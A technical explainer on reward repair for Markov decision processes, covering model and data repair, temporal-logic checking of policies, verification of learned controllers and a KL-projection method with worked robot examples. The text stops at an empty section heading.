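# Reward repair: changing a reward function so that the optimal policy respects a specification

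## What reward repair is

Reward repair is a technique that draws on reinforcement learning and formal verification. A designer uses it when they have a mathematical model of a decision-maker, such as a robot or a car controller, and find that the behaviour that earns the most reward breaks a rule. The designer then changes only the reward function, by as little as is needed to make the behaviour follow the rule. *Model, Data and Reward Repair* (Ghosh, Jha and colleagues, 2018), a short workshop paper, defined the problem alongside two related techniques that change other parts of the model.

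### Markov decision processes and optimal policies

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Ghosh and colleagues attach rewards to states (other authors attach them to actions or transitions), and they add a labelling function that marks states with words such as "changedLane" so that rules can refer to them.

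A policy gives the action to take in each state. A deterministic policy picks one action per state, while a randomised policy assigns probabilities to several. Following a policy from the start state produces a trajectory, which is one complete sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards. Most work discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. With γ = 0.9, three successive rewards of 1 add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the process never ends.

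Transitions are random, so one policy can produce many trajectories, and the natural score for a policy is its expected return. An optimal policy maximises the expected discounted return from every state, the criterion used in *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* (2022). With finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy is stationary, meaning that it chooses actions in the same way every time it visits a given state. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) relies on this standard fact in a safety proof. The optimal policy can also be deterministic.

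Real decision-makers, people especially, do not always take the best route, and a second model of behaviour allows for that. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to recover a reward function from demonstrations, a task that researchers call inverse reinforcement learning. They needed a formula for how likely each demonstration is, given a reward. In the version that Ghosh and colleagues adopt, the probability of a trajectory U is

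P(U) = (1/Z) × exp(return of U) × (product of the transition probabilities along U)

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and the return is an undiscounted sum. High-return trajectories are exponentially more likely than low-return ones, but every trajectory that the environment permits keeps some probability. Ghosh and colleagues also take the reward in a state to be a weighted sum of features of that state (which lane the car is in, how far it is from danger), so that learning a reward means learning the weights.

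### A robot with three routes

For example, a robot chooses once among three routes and always takes the route it chooses. The rule is that the robot must never enter a forbidden zone.

| Route | Return | Keeps the rule? | Probability under the maximum-entropy model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Through the forbidden zone | 3 | No | 66.5% |
| Detour | 2 | Yes | 24.5% |
| Staying put | 1 | Yes | 9.0% |

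The formula above gives the last column by dividing each of e³ ≈ 20.1, e² ≈ 7.4 and e¹ ≈ 2.7 by their sum, 30.2. Each extra unit of return multiplies the probability by about 2.7.

The optimal policy goes through the zone because whoever wrote the reward did not include the rule. The planner has made no error, since the route through the zone is the best one under these rewards. Better planning or more computing power would only produce the same violation more reliably.

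### The 2018 definition

Ghosh and colleagues define reward repair as an optimisation problem with four inputs: an MDP M, a logical formula φ that expresses the rule, a set of allowed repairs (models that differ from M only in their reward function), and a measure of how far a repaired model is from M. The task is to find M*, the model closest to M among the allowed models that satisfy φ.

The set of allowed repairs and the cost function strongly affect what the repaired robot does. Suppose, in the three-route example, that the cost is the sum of squared changes to the three returns. If the designer may change only the forbidden route's return, it has to fall from 3 to just under 2, at a cost of slightly more than 1. If the designer may also change the detour's return, lowering the forbidden route's return by slightly more than 0.5 and raising the detour's by 0.5 reduces the cost to slightly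 more than 0.5. If the designer may change only the return for staying put, it has to rise from 1 to just above 3, at a cost of slightly more than 4, and the robot then follows the rule by doing nothing. All three repairs correctly solve the problem as the designer posed it, but only the first two produce a useful robot.

The definition requires the model M* to satisfy φ. Under the usual convention in probabilistic model checking, an MDP satisfies a bound on probability only if every policy does. Rewards play no part in that check, so read literally, the definition would never allow a change of reward to turn a failing model into a passing one. It makes sense only if φ applies to the policy that is optimal under the repaired reward, which is how Ghosh and colleagues describe it in prose. They compute such repairs in two ways. One projects the distribution over trajectories onto the trajectories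 that obey the rules. The other, used in a study of a car overtaking a van, adjusts the reward weights until the safe action has the higher value.

Reward repair is one step in a longer procedure called Trusted Machine Learning. The procedure first learns a model from data, using maximum likelihood for the transition probabilities or inverse reinforcement learning for the reward, and then checks whether the model satisfies φ. If it does, the procedure stops. If not, the procedure tries model repair (changing the transition probabilities) or reward repair, depending on which part is to be modified. If neither formulation has a solution, it tries data repair, which alters the training data slightly, relearns the model and checks again. If that also fails, it reports that none of its repairs can satisfy φ.

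Data repair therefore comes last, although it changes the earliest step. The paper doesn't explain this order. One plausible reason is that data repair has a learning problem nested inside its optimisation, since each candidate change to the data would produce a different trained model.

### Model repair and data repair

Model repair adds a small correction to each adjustable transition probability. The corrections to the transitions out of each state must sum to zero, so that the probabilities still add up to one, and they may not create or remove transitions. Within those limits, the method looks for the smallest corrections that make the formula true, typically measured by their sum of squares.

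Ghosh and colleagues tested model repair on a simulated wireless sensor network, a three-by-three grid of nodes that pass messages towards a base station. Each node sometimes ignores a message and sometimes fails to forward it. They set an upper limit on the expected number of forwarding attempts a message needs to cross the grid from corner to corner. The learned model met a limit of 100 attempts without repair. It did not meet a limit of 40, and model repair corrected this by lowering the probability that a node ignores a message, by 0.045 for nodes in the rows nearest the field and the base station and by 0.04 for the others. With a limit of 19, the solver found no feasible correction.

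That last case was handled with data repair, which leaves the learning algorithm alone and reweights or drops examples until the relearned model passes. The example assumes that 40% of the forwarding traces ended in success and 60% in failure, and the solver chooses how heavily to count each kind. It found weights that meet the limit of 19, but they are drastic. Failed forwards count for one hundred-thousandth as much as successful ones, which raises the learned chance of a successful forward from 0.4 to above 0.9999. For the two nodes whose "ignore" traces were also adjustable, the learned chance of ignoring a message falls from one half to about 5%.

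Whether this counts as a repair depends on whether the discarded traces were corrupt. If they were, the new model is closer to the truth. If they were accurate and 60% of forwards do fail, the new model satisfies the limit but the physical network still doesn't. The paper motivates data repair with noisy data, where the discarded traces are corrupt, but the optimisation cannot distinguish corrupt traces from accurate records of failures.

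Whether model repair makes sense similarly depends on whether the real system can be changed to match the repaired model. Lowering the probability that a node ignores a message is a sensible repair when an engineer can reprogram the nodes to ignore fewer messages. But if the probability describes radio interference, lowering it only makes the model inaccurate.

Reward repair would have been useless in the sensor network, for a different reason. The reward there adds 1 for every forwarding attempt, and the property limits the total to 19. Scoring each attempt as 0.1 would meet that limit, but the messages would still take as many attempts. Reward repair is useful only when the reward guides the choice of actions and the property concerns something other than the reward.

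### Where the term comes from

Model repair is the oldest of the three techniques. Bartocci, Grosu and colleagues introduced it for probabilistic models in *Model Repair for Probabilistic Systems* (2011). Their definition has the form that reward repair later took: a model that fails a formula, a restricted set of permitted changes and a cost function to minimise. They cite a weaker forerunner by Buccafurri, Eiter, Gottlob and Leone, who in 1999 repaired non-probabilistic models by adding and deleting transitions, but without a cost function.

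Bartocci and colleagues give the example of a die simulated with coin tosses. A fair coin gives each face a probability of 1/6. If the specification limits the chance of rolling a one to 1/8, the repair biases the coin, or several coins by different amounts, as little as possible. Another example is an attack on the servers that translate web addresses, in which an intruder floods a server with forged replies. The defender can control only the range of port numbers from which the intruder has to guess. With model repair, the smallest range that keeps the attack's chance of success at or below 5% is 5 ports when the server makes one request and 47 when it makes ten. The formal definition also limits the repair to what can be controlled. A state is controllable if the repair may change the transitions out of it.

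A repair does not always exist. In one small model, the probability of reaching the target states is (8v² + 2)/(4v² + 3), where v is the only adjustable parameter. This probability is smallest at v = 0, where it equals 2/3, so no value of v can satisfy a specification that requires a lower probability.

*Trusted Machine Learning for Probabilistic Models* (2016), by Ghosh, Lincoln and colleagues at SRI International, extended model repair to models learned from data and added data repair. Its case study was a car controller that meets a slow vehicle ahead. Model repair succeeded when the probability that the car slows down had to be above 0.8. When that probability had to be below 0.1, model repair failed and data repair succeeded. The paper does not include reward repair, which would not apply to its models. They are Markov chains, which move from state to state at random with no actions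 to choose, so there is no optimal policy for a reward function to influence. The paper left MDPs to future work.

The name "reward repair" appeared in a patent application before it appeared in the 2018 workshop paper. *Systems and Methods for Machine Learning Using a Trusted Model* (Ghosh, Lincoln and Ramamurthy, 2017) lists it as one of three repairs. The US patent office published the application on 21 December 2017, and it claims priority from a provisional filing of June 2016. The patent, granted to SRI International under the same title in January 2021, describes reward repair as projecting the reward function onto a subspace where the constraint holds. It formally defines only model repair and data repair, however, so the definition of reward repair as a minimum-cost problem has to come from the 2018 paper. The patent's procedure is also more gradual than the paper's. It tries small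 corrections first, permits larger ones if those fail, and finally notifies the user, who may relax the constraint and start again.

Other researchers have since used the phrase for a different task. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents an algorithm called Preference-Based Reward Repair. It starts with a reward function that a person wrote as a stand-in for their true objective, and uses that person's preferences to learn a correction term to add to it. It too tries to leave most of the original reward unchanged, and its loss function favours correcting only the transitions that wrongly receive a high reward. But its target is the person's true objective, which nobody has written down, whereas the 2018 problem has an explicit rule that a program can check.

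### Three ways to respect a specification

"The policy respects the specification" can mean at least three things, and a repair that achieves one may be far from achieving the others.

The weakest requirement is that the deterministic optimal policy never violates the rule. In the three-route example, lowering the return of the forbidden route from 3 to 1.9 is enough, because a robot that always makes the best choice then takes the detour every time. Ghosh and colleagues apply this test to the repair in their car study by checking the best action in each state.

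A designer may instead have a randomised policy and want it to violate the rule with a probability below some bound. Specifications in probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how likely events are over time, usually take this form. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a car behind a slow truck, which should eventually change lanes or reduce speed with a probability greater than 0.99. The repair to 1.9 is poor by this standard. A robot that follows the maximum-entropy model still enters the forbidden zone 39.8% of the time, because a return of 1.9 is only slightly lower than a return of 2. Reducing this to 1% requires lowering the forbidden route's return to about −2.3, a change of 5.3, whereas a change of 1.1 was enough to change the optimal policy.

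The strictest requirement is that no run of the system ever violates the rule, including runs in which the robot explores during training or chance affects the outcome. Changing the reward is a poor way to guarantee this, because in the maximum-entropy model a forbidden route with any finite return still has a nonzero probability. A hard guarantee usually requires restricting which actions the agent can take. *Reinforcement Learning for Task Specifications with Action-Constraints* studies a supervisor, a component that imposes such restrictions, and gives a condition that holds exactly when a supervisor can enforce a given rule.

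The three demands differ even more when the environment is unpredictable. Suppose the detour runs along the edge of the forbidden zone, and the floor is so slippery that a robot taking the detour has a 5% chance of sliding into the zone. Changing the reward function can change which actions the robot prefers but not their consequences, so the detour's risk stays at 5%. A designer who accepts a 10% risk can still repair the reward so that the robot prefers the detour. If the limit is 1%, the robot has to stay put. If a robot standing still also had a 2% chance of ending up in the zone, no reward function would satisfy that limit, and the designer would have to make the floor less slippery, move the robot or accept a looser rule.

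## Checking a policy against the specification, before and after a repair

Before repairing a reward, a designer needs to know how often the current policy breaks the rule and whether any policy could follow it. Once the designer has written the rule as a formula, nearly the same computation gives both answers.

### From a plain rule to a formula

To state the rule against entering the forbidden zone, the designer first labels every state inside it "zone". Temporal logics add operators for time to "and", "or" and "not" (written ¬). In linear temporal logic (LTL), G means "at every step", so the rule is G ¬zone, which is a safety property. F means "at some step", so a rule that the robot must eventually reach its dock is F dock. The formula a W b means that a holds until b happens, or forever if b never happens.

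An LTL formula is true or false of one whole trajectory, so it cannot express that a violation is tolerable if it is rare. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can. Its formulas have the form Pr~b[ψ], where ψ describes trajectories, b is a probability and ~ is one of <, ≤, > and ≥. A safety example is Pr≤0.01[F collision], which allows at most a 1% chance that the car ever collides. The lane-change rule of Ghosh and colleagues is an "eventually" formula:

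Pr>0.99[F (changedLane or reducedSpeed)]

They call this a safety property, although textbooks would class the part in brackets as a liveness property, which says that something good eventually happens. The difference matters for testing because a collision is visible as soon as it occurs, but no finite test can show that a car has broken the liveness rule. Even after following the truck for an hour, the car may still change lanes. Ghosh and colleagues note that a real controller would use formulas with time limits, such as F≤10 in place of F, which gives the car ten steps to change lanes.

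A controller can also satisfy the formula in a way the designer did not intend. The 2016 preprint by Ghosh and colleagues uses the model checker PRISM to check the same formula on a seven-state model of the car, and the model passes without repair. But the car in that model slows down with probability of only about 0.18, so it passes mainly by changing lanes. The formula needs a safety formula alongside it, because it doesn't mention collisions and a car that changed lanes into oncoming traffic would satisfy it.

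### Rules that depend on the past

"Do not enter the lab after the workshop without washing" is harder to check, because being in the lab is a violation only if the robot has been in the workshop and has not washed since. In LTL the rule is G(workshop → (¬lab W washroom)). When the robot is in the corridor, its location doesn't show whether it has washed. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) describes the same difficulty for an agent on a grid that has to visit region A and then region B. In the same cell, the agent should move towards A if it has not been there yet and towards B if it has.

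The remedy is a product MDP, which adds a small memory to the state. For the lab rule, the memory needs three values, and it changes according to the room that the robot enters:

| Memory | Enters workshop | Enters washroom | Enters lab | Enters corridor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Unwashed | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Unwashed | Unwashed | Clean | Violated | Unwashed |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

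A table like this is a finite automaton, and software can derive one from a temporal-logic formula. Each state of the product pairs a room with a memory value, such as (corridor, unwashed), so four rooms and three memory values give 12 states. Under action a, the probability of moving from (s, m) to (s′, m′) is P(s′ | s, a) if the table gives m′ for memory m and room s′, and zero otherwise. The rewards do not change. Aksaray and colleagues define the product in the same way, except that they update the memory using the label of the state the agent leaves, which delays each update by one step.

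In the product, following the rule means never reaching a state whose memory is "violated". The product also lets the designer repair the reward with a penalty on (lab, violated), which deters only the violation. A penalty on the lab in the original four-room model would deter clean visits as much as unwashed ones.

When a rule has a deadline, the state also needs to include the time step, because the right action may depend on how much time remains. Aksaray and colleagues do this, which turns 12 states into 252 for time steps 0 to 20.

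Ghosh and colleagues avoided products in their 2016 preprint because they typically make the state space much larger, often exponentially. If a robot must inspect k rooms in any order before it returns to its dock, the memory has to record which rooms it has already inspected. There are 2ᵏ possibilities, which is 1,024 for ten rooms and more than a million for twenty. The lab rule only triples the number of states, so the objection is weak for short rules. A method that works on whole trajectories avoids the product but still has to check each one's history to see whether the robot washed.

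### What a model checker computes

PRISM and Storm are widely used model checkers for probabilistic systems. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and the checker computes the probability p(s) of ever reaching a violation from each state s. Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues, in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, give the equations:

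- p(s) = 1 if s is itself a violation
- p(s) = 0 if no violation is reachable from s
- p(s) = the sum over next states s′ of P(s′ | s, π(s)) × p(s′) otherwise

Here π(s) is the action that the policy takes in s. The equations are linear and have exactly one solution.

Suppose the robot has just left the workshop with a delivery for the lab and is in the state (corridor, unwashed). It can go straight to the lab or go to the washroom first by either of two passages. Both passages run past the lab door, and people sometimes block the way. After washing, the robot makes its delivery and stops.

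| Action | Reaches the washroom | Returns to the corridor | Enters the lab unwashed | Chance of ever violating the rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straight to the lab | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Main passage | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 2.17% |
| Back passage | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1.04% |

The last column comes from the equations. For a robot that always uses the main passage, p = 0.02 + 0.08p, so p = 0.02/0.92. For the back passage, p = 0.01/0.96, which is slightly more than the 1% risk of a single attempt because a robot that has to turn back runs the risk again.

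To find the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve, the checker replaces the policy's action with the best one available:

p(s) = the minimum over actions a of the sum of P(s′ | s, a) × p(s′)

One way to solve this equation is to start with p = 0 everywhere except at violations and apply the equation repeatedly. In the corridor, this gives 0.01, then 0.0104, then 0.010416, and the values settle at about 1.04%. Replacing the minimum with a maximum gives the highest probability of a violation under any policy, which is 100% here. In PRISM, the two queries are Pmin=? and Pmax=?.

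These two numbers show whether reward repair can help. If the maximum is within the bound, every policy satisfies the rule, whatever the reward. If the minimum exceeds the bound, no reward can repair the controller, as with the robot on the slippery floor. With a bound of 5%, a repair may steer the robot to either passage. With a bound of 2%, it has to make the back passage optimal. With a bound of 1%, neither passage is safe enough, so changing the reward won't help.

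If the minimum is within the bound and the designer can set the reward freely for every action in every product state, a suitable reward exists. A reward of 1 for the action the safest policy takes and 0 for any other action makes that policy optimal, though it ignores everything the original reward was for. Restrictions on the reward can remove this guarantee. If the reward has to be a weighted sum of a few features, as in the 2018 car study, there may be no weights that make the safe policy optimal.

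The designer also has to choose which state the check starts from. In the car study, Ghosh and colleagues call the original policy unsafe because in state S1, directly behind the van, it drives forward into the van. But the car starts one state earlier, in S0, where the same policy changes lanes. If lane changes always succeed, the car never reaches S1, and a model checker that started from S0 would report a violation probability of zero. The repaired policy changes lanes in S1 too, so it also passes the stricter test of acting safely from there. That test is useful if the car could start in S1 or a lane change can fail.

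### Controllers too large to model-check

A controller that combines a neural network with continuous sensor readings usually has too many states for these equations. The designer can instead run it many times and count violations. If each run independently violates the rule with probability p, the chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance equals 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), so zero violations gives a 95% upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A bound of 0.01 therefore takes about 300 runs without a violation, and a bound of 0.001 takes about 3,000. A single violation raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, so a bound of 0.01 then takes about 470 runs in total.

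The rule assumes that the test runs resemble deployment runs and that nobody chose the policy because it passed. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of completing 300 runs without a violation. If a designer trains 20 such policies and tests them all, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The selected policy therefore needs to be tested again on a fresh set of runs.

Sampling works for bounds like 0.01, but it can't establish that a violation never happens. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) tried to prove safety on CartPole, a standard task in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. They selected six decision-tree policies with near-maximal return and checked whether each would stay safe for 200 steps. None passed, and they could verify one for only 27 steps. Their verifier tracks whole regions of possible states and slightly overestimates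 them, so a pass proves safety, but a safe policy may also fail. They did find actual failing episodes for two of the six policies, one of which failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting positions.

A test of 1,000 runs would almost always miss that fault, and finding no failures would support an upper bound of only 0.003 on the failure rate. Supporting a bound as low as the policy's actual failure rate would take about 25 million runs without a failure. Whether the fault matters depends on the specification. The policy easily satisfies a PCTL bound of 0.01 but breaks a rule that allows no violations.

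The reward in CartPole already fully covers the safety rule, since the controller earns a point for every step until it fails. König and colleagues explain that the few bad starting positions are hard to detect from average return because there are many good ones. The fault lies in the training, since the reward ranks a policy that never fails above one that sometimes does, but a designer who saw only the failed verification might try to repair the reward.

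### Why the retrained policy needs its own check

The checks on a small MDP apply to the policy that is optimal in the model. In practice, the designer often uses a learning algorithm to train a policy on the repaired reward, then deploys that policy. The learned policy can violate the specification even when the repair was correct.

The transition model may be wrong. Suppose the designer chose the back passage to meet the 2% bound, but the true chance of drifting into the lab there is 3% per attempt. The robot then violates the rule 3.1% of the time, and the main passage would have been safer. Errors of this size are easy to make, because an estimate of 1% from 100 logged trips is based on a single event.

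The optimisation may be approximate, which is a bigger problem after a minimal reward repair because the repair changes the reward only until the safe action is slightly better than the unsafe one. In the three-route example, lowering the forbidden route's return to 1.9 leaves it only 0.1 below the detour's, so a learner that overestimates the forbidden route's return and underestimates the detour's by a little more than 0.05 each chooses the wrong route. Similarly, if the robot in the corridor mistakenly goes straight to the lab 1% of the time instead of taking the back passage, its violation probability rises from 1.04% to 2.07%, which is over the bound. A designer can protect against such errors by requiring a larger margin, but this means changing the reward more.

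Training also varies with the random seed. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) trained existing car-following controllers for another 200,000 steps with STL-Gym, a tool that builds rewards from temporal-logic formulas. The return fell substantially for some seeds, and every resulting controller had violations in testing. Kresse and colleagues also note that retraining changes a policy everywhere, so it can introduce failures in situations that the old policy handled well.

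Repeating the check at each stage helps locate the fault. If the optimal policy fails in the model, the reward or the rule needs revision. If the optimal policy passes but the trained policy fails in the same model, the problem is in the learning, and changing the reward again would help only by widening the margin. If the trained policy passes in the model but fails in the real system, the transition model is wrong.

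### Finding and fixing faults in learned policies

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists three kinds of output that a verifier can return for a trained policy, beyond a pass or a fail: a counterexample, a guarantee about which states the policy can reach, and a list of the unsafe regions. Several recent methods use this output to modify the policy and then check it again. They don't change the reward, so they are alternatives to reward repair when the trained policy is at fault.

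König and colleagues' method traces each failure back to earlier states and starts half of the new training episodes there. On MountainCarContinuous, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, none of the 12 original policies provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every start. After at most five rounds of retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof. The same loop run from ordinary starting positions succeeded in 46 of 60, so most of the improvement came from repeated training and checking, and the counterexamples added less. On CartPole, the average number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but the verifier usually ran out of memory and no run reached a proof for all 200 steps. The average return also fell, from 496 to 423.

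Kresse and colleagues edit the policy directly. Their controllers divide the state space into cells and take one action in each. When verification fails, their algorithm searches backwards for the last point where a different action would have avoided the danger, changes the action in those cells and verifies the policy again. One car controller showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 simulated runs, yet the verifier found a possible violation after three steps. Changing the action in 39 cells was enough to prove the controller safe. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether those cells contained rare real failures or false alarms. In the car-following task, the repair made all five controllers provably safe and raised their average return from 2,434 to 3,861.

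In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues look for the decision that caused a failure, which may come well before the failure itself. They define a fault as an action taken in a state where safety can still be guaranteed, when at least one possible outcome of the action leads to a state where it cannot. If a car crashes at a bend, for example, the fault may have been accelerating on the straight before it. Their procedure uses biased simulation to search for unsafe runs, finds the faults in them, and changes the policy as little as possible so that it acts differently in the states where those faults occurred. When the simulation finds no new faults, they switch to a formal verifier.

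The verifier proved the final policy safe in six of the 21 test problems in the results table. In another 12, the policy became safer but the verifier ran out of time or memory. Simulation alone usually found as much as simulation and verification together. The one clear exception was a problem in which a truck drives on an icy road, where simulation alone left the policy unsafe from 29.3% of the starting states and adding verification reduced this to zero. After repair, most policies reached their goals at least as often as before, but in one block-stacking problem the success rate fell from 91.8% to 37.4% because the changed policy got stuck in loops. A check after a repair should therefore measure success at the original task as well as compliance with the rule.

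In another icy-road problem no safe policy exists, because the truck may slide past its packages whatever it does. The policy was unsafe from every starting state both before and after the repair. Cascioli and colleagues stop their procedure in such cases, since it would otherwise keep finding unsafe runs that contain no faults to fix. On a model small enough to check, computing the minimum violation probability before the repair would have shown that no policy was safe.

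## Giving rule-breaking trajectories zero probability

Once the checks show that the current policy breaks the rule and that some policy could follow it, the designer can choose a repair. Ghosh and colleagues start with P, the probabilities that the maximum-entropy model gives to whole trajectories, and look for its projection Q, the closest distribution under which the rules hold. They then estimate a new reward from Q, which raises further difficulties when transitions are random.

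### What the projection minimises

"Closest" means having the smallest KL divergence from P:

KL(Q‖P) = the sum over trajectories U of Q(U) × ln(Q(U)/P(U))

The divergence is zero when Q equals P. It is infinite if Q gives any probability to a trajectory that is impossible under P, so the projection never gives probability to trajectories that the environment doesn't permit. The reverse divergence, KL(P‖Q), is infinite whenever Q gives zero probability to a violation that is possible under P, so minimising it could never remove such a violation completely.

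A rule such as "at every step t, the robot is outside the zone" contains a variable, t. Substituting a particular value for each variable in a rule produces a grounding of the rule, such as "at step 3, the robot is outside the zone". The groundings of all the rules are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and φᵢ(U) is 1 if grounding i is true of trajectory U and 0 if it is false. The average of φᵢ under Q, written E_Q[φᵢ], is therefore the probability that grounding i is true of a trajectory drawn from Q.

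Ideally every E_Q[φᵢ] would equal 1. Ghosh and colleagues allow shortfalls but charge for them. They choose Q and a set of slack variables ζᵢ to

minimise KL(Q‖P) + C × (the sum of the ζᵢ)

subject to λᵢ × (1 − E_Q[φᵢ]) ≤ ζᵢ and ζᵢ ≥ 0 for every i

Here 1 − E_Q[φᵢ] is the probability of violating grounding i, λᵢ is the importance of that grounding's rule, ζᵢ is the weighted violation that the designer tolerates, and C is the penalty per unit of ζᵢ.

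### Solving for Q

Slack costs something, so the best solution uses as little of it as the constraint allows, which means that ζᵢ = λᵢ × (1 − E_Q[φᵢ]). Substituting this into the objective removes the slack variables. Since an expectation under Q is a sum weighted by Q(U), everything then fits into one sum:

the sum over U of Q(U) × [ln(Q(U)/P(U)) + c(U)]

where c(U) = C × (the sum of λᵢ × [1 − φᵢ(U)]) is the total penalty for the groundings that U violates. Now define

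Q*(U) = (1/Z) × P(U) × exp(−c(U))

with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms shows that ln(Q/P) + c equals ln(Q/Q*) − ln Z, so the whole objective equals KL(Q‖Q*) − ln Z. The term ln Z doesn't depend on Q, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are equal. The unique minimum is therefore at Q = Q*.

The projection thus multiplies the probability of each trajectory by exp(−c(U)) and rescales. In the maximum-entropy model, where probability is proportional to the exponential of the return, this has the same effect as subtracting c(U) from the trajectory's return.

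The formula Ghosh and colleagues published omits C. It is correct if C is 1 or if the designer has already multiplied the weights by C. But if the designer sets C to 10 and λ to 1 in the optimisation problem, the published formula gives a penalty of 1 instead of the correct 10.

When the weights are finite, the result also depends on how the designer writes the rule. If the rule has one grounding per step, a trajectory that spends three steps in the zone gets a penalty of 3λ. If the rule is a single statement about the whole trajectory, the penalty is only λ. With C = λ = 1, the per-step version multiplies that trajectory's probability by about 0.05 before rescaling, and the single statement multiplies it by about 0.37.

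### Posterior regularisation and logic rules

The method comes from research on language. In *Posterior Regularization for Structured Latent Variable Models*, Ganchev, Graça and colleagues (2010) trained models to infer hidden structure, such as the part of speech of each word, from text with few or no labels. They had general knowledge that was hard to build into the model, such as that a sentence should contain at least one verb. To use this knowledge, they projected the model's distribution over labellings onto the set of distributions that satisfy such constraints on average, and trained the model towards the projection. Ghosh and colleagues cite a result from this paper for the form of Q.

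In the main version of Ganchev and colleagues' method, the designer sets a limit b on an expected quantity instead of choosing the penalty λ directly, and the optimisation finds the λ that meets the limit. If the quantity is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, its expectation is the probability of a violation. For a single rule and no slack, λ is the nonnegative number that maximises −bλ − ln Z(λ). In the 2018 method, the designer fixes the penalty in advance and has to compute Q to learn how often violations still occur. Setting b is more convenient when the specification already contains a bound, such as a violation probability of at most 1%.

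The version with logical rules, groundings and preset weights comes from Hu, Ma and colleagues (2016), *Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*. Their solution keeps the factor C. They apply the projection to a neural network's predictions to obtain a "teacher" that respects the rules, then train the network to match both the teacher and the labelled data. They also allow truth values between 0 and 1, and one of their two ways to combine statements with "and" averages their truth values. Averaging would be a poor choice for a safety rule, because a trajectory that enters the zone at one step out of 100 would have a truth value of 0.99, and even a λ of 10 would reduce its weight by only about 10%.

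### The three routes under increasing penalties

In the three-route example there is one rule with one grounding. The forbidden route violates it and the other two routes satisfy it. With C = 1, the projection gives these probabilities:

| Penalty λ | Forbidden route's return minus λ | Forbidden | Detour | Staying put | KL(Q‖P) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 0 |
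| 1 | 2 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 0.12 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 30.7% | 50.6% | 18.6% | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 0.73 |
| 10 | −7 | 0.009% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.09 |
| Limit as λ grows | No finite value | 0 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 1.09 |

The row for λ = 1 can be checked by multiplying 0.665 by e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, which gives 0.245. The three weights are 0.245, 0.245 and 0.090, and dividing each by their sum of 0.579 gives the probabilities in the table. In the table's case with C = 10 and λ = 1, the correct violation probability is 0.009%, while the printed formula, which omits the factor C, gives 42.2%.

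### Zero probability only in the limit

Ghosh and colleagues write that for large λ the exponent is −∞ and the probability of a violating trajectory is therefore zero. Strictly, any finite λ leaves some probability. If violations have probability v under P, a single penalty λ reduces this to

v × e^(−λ) / (v × e^(−λ) + 1 − v)

which is positive for every finite λ. Solving for λ gives the penalty needed to bring the violation probability down to a bound b:

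λ = ln[v × (1 − b) / (b × (1 − v))]

For the robot, a bound of 1% needs λ ≈ 5.3, a bound of 0.1% needs 7.6 and a bound of 0.01% needs 9.9. Each tenfold reduction in the bound adds about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, to λ. A moderate penalty is therefore enough to make violations very unlikely in this model, but a bound of exactly zero would require an infinite penalty. Hu and colleagues allow for this by letting λ be infinite for what they call a hard rule.

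The limiting distribution is ordinary conditional probability. It is P given that the rule holds, so the detour's probability is 0.245/0.335 = 0.731 and that of staying put is 0.090/0.335 = 0.269. Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, include a short proof that this is the closest distribution with no violations. Let A be the set of compliant trajectories and P(A) their total probability. For any Q that gives all its probability to A,

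KL(Q‖P) = KL(Q‖P given A) + ln(1/P(A))

The second term is the same for every such Q, and the first is zero only when Q is the conditional distribution. The smallest KL divergence from the original distribution that removes all violations is therefore ln(1/P(A)), which for the robot is −ln 0.335 = 1.09. It would have been only 0.01 if 99% of the original behaviour had been compliant, and 13.8 if one trajectory in a million had been compliant.

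Trésor and Lukashchuk are mainly interested in events with probability zero, where this formula fails. If P(A) is zero, any distribution that gives all its probability to A has infinite KL divergence from P. In a finite MDP under the maximum-entropy model, P(A) is zero only when every trajectory the environment permits breaks the rule.

The method with slack fails without raising an error in that situation. If every trajectory violates the rule once, they all receive the same penalty, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled, so Q equals P. The calculation then returns the unrepaired behaviour, with a KL divergence of zero. Ganchev and colleagues avoid the problem in their main version by assuming that at least one distribution meets the constraints. A designer who uses slack should compute the violation probability under Q before using Q.

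### Relative and absolute probabilities

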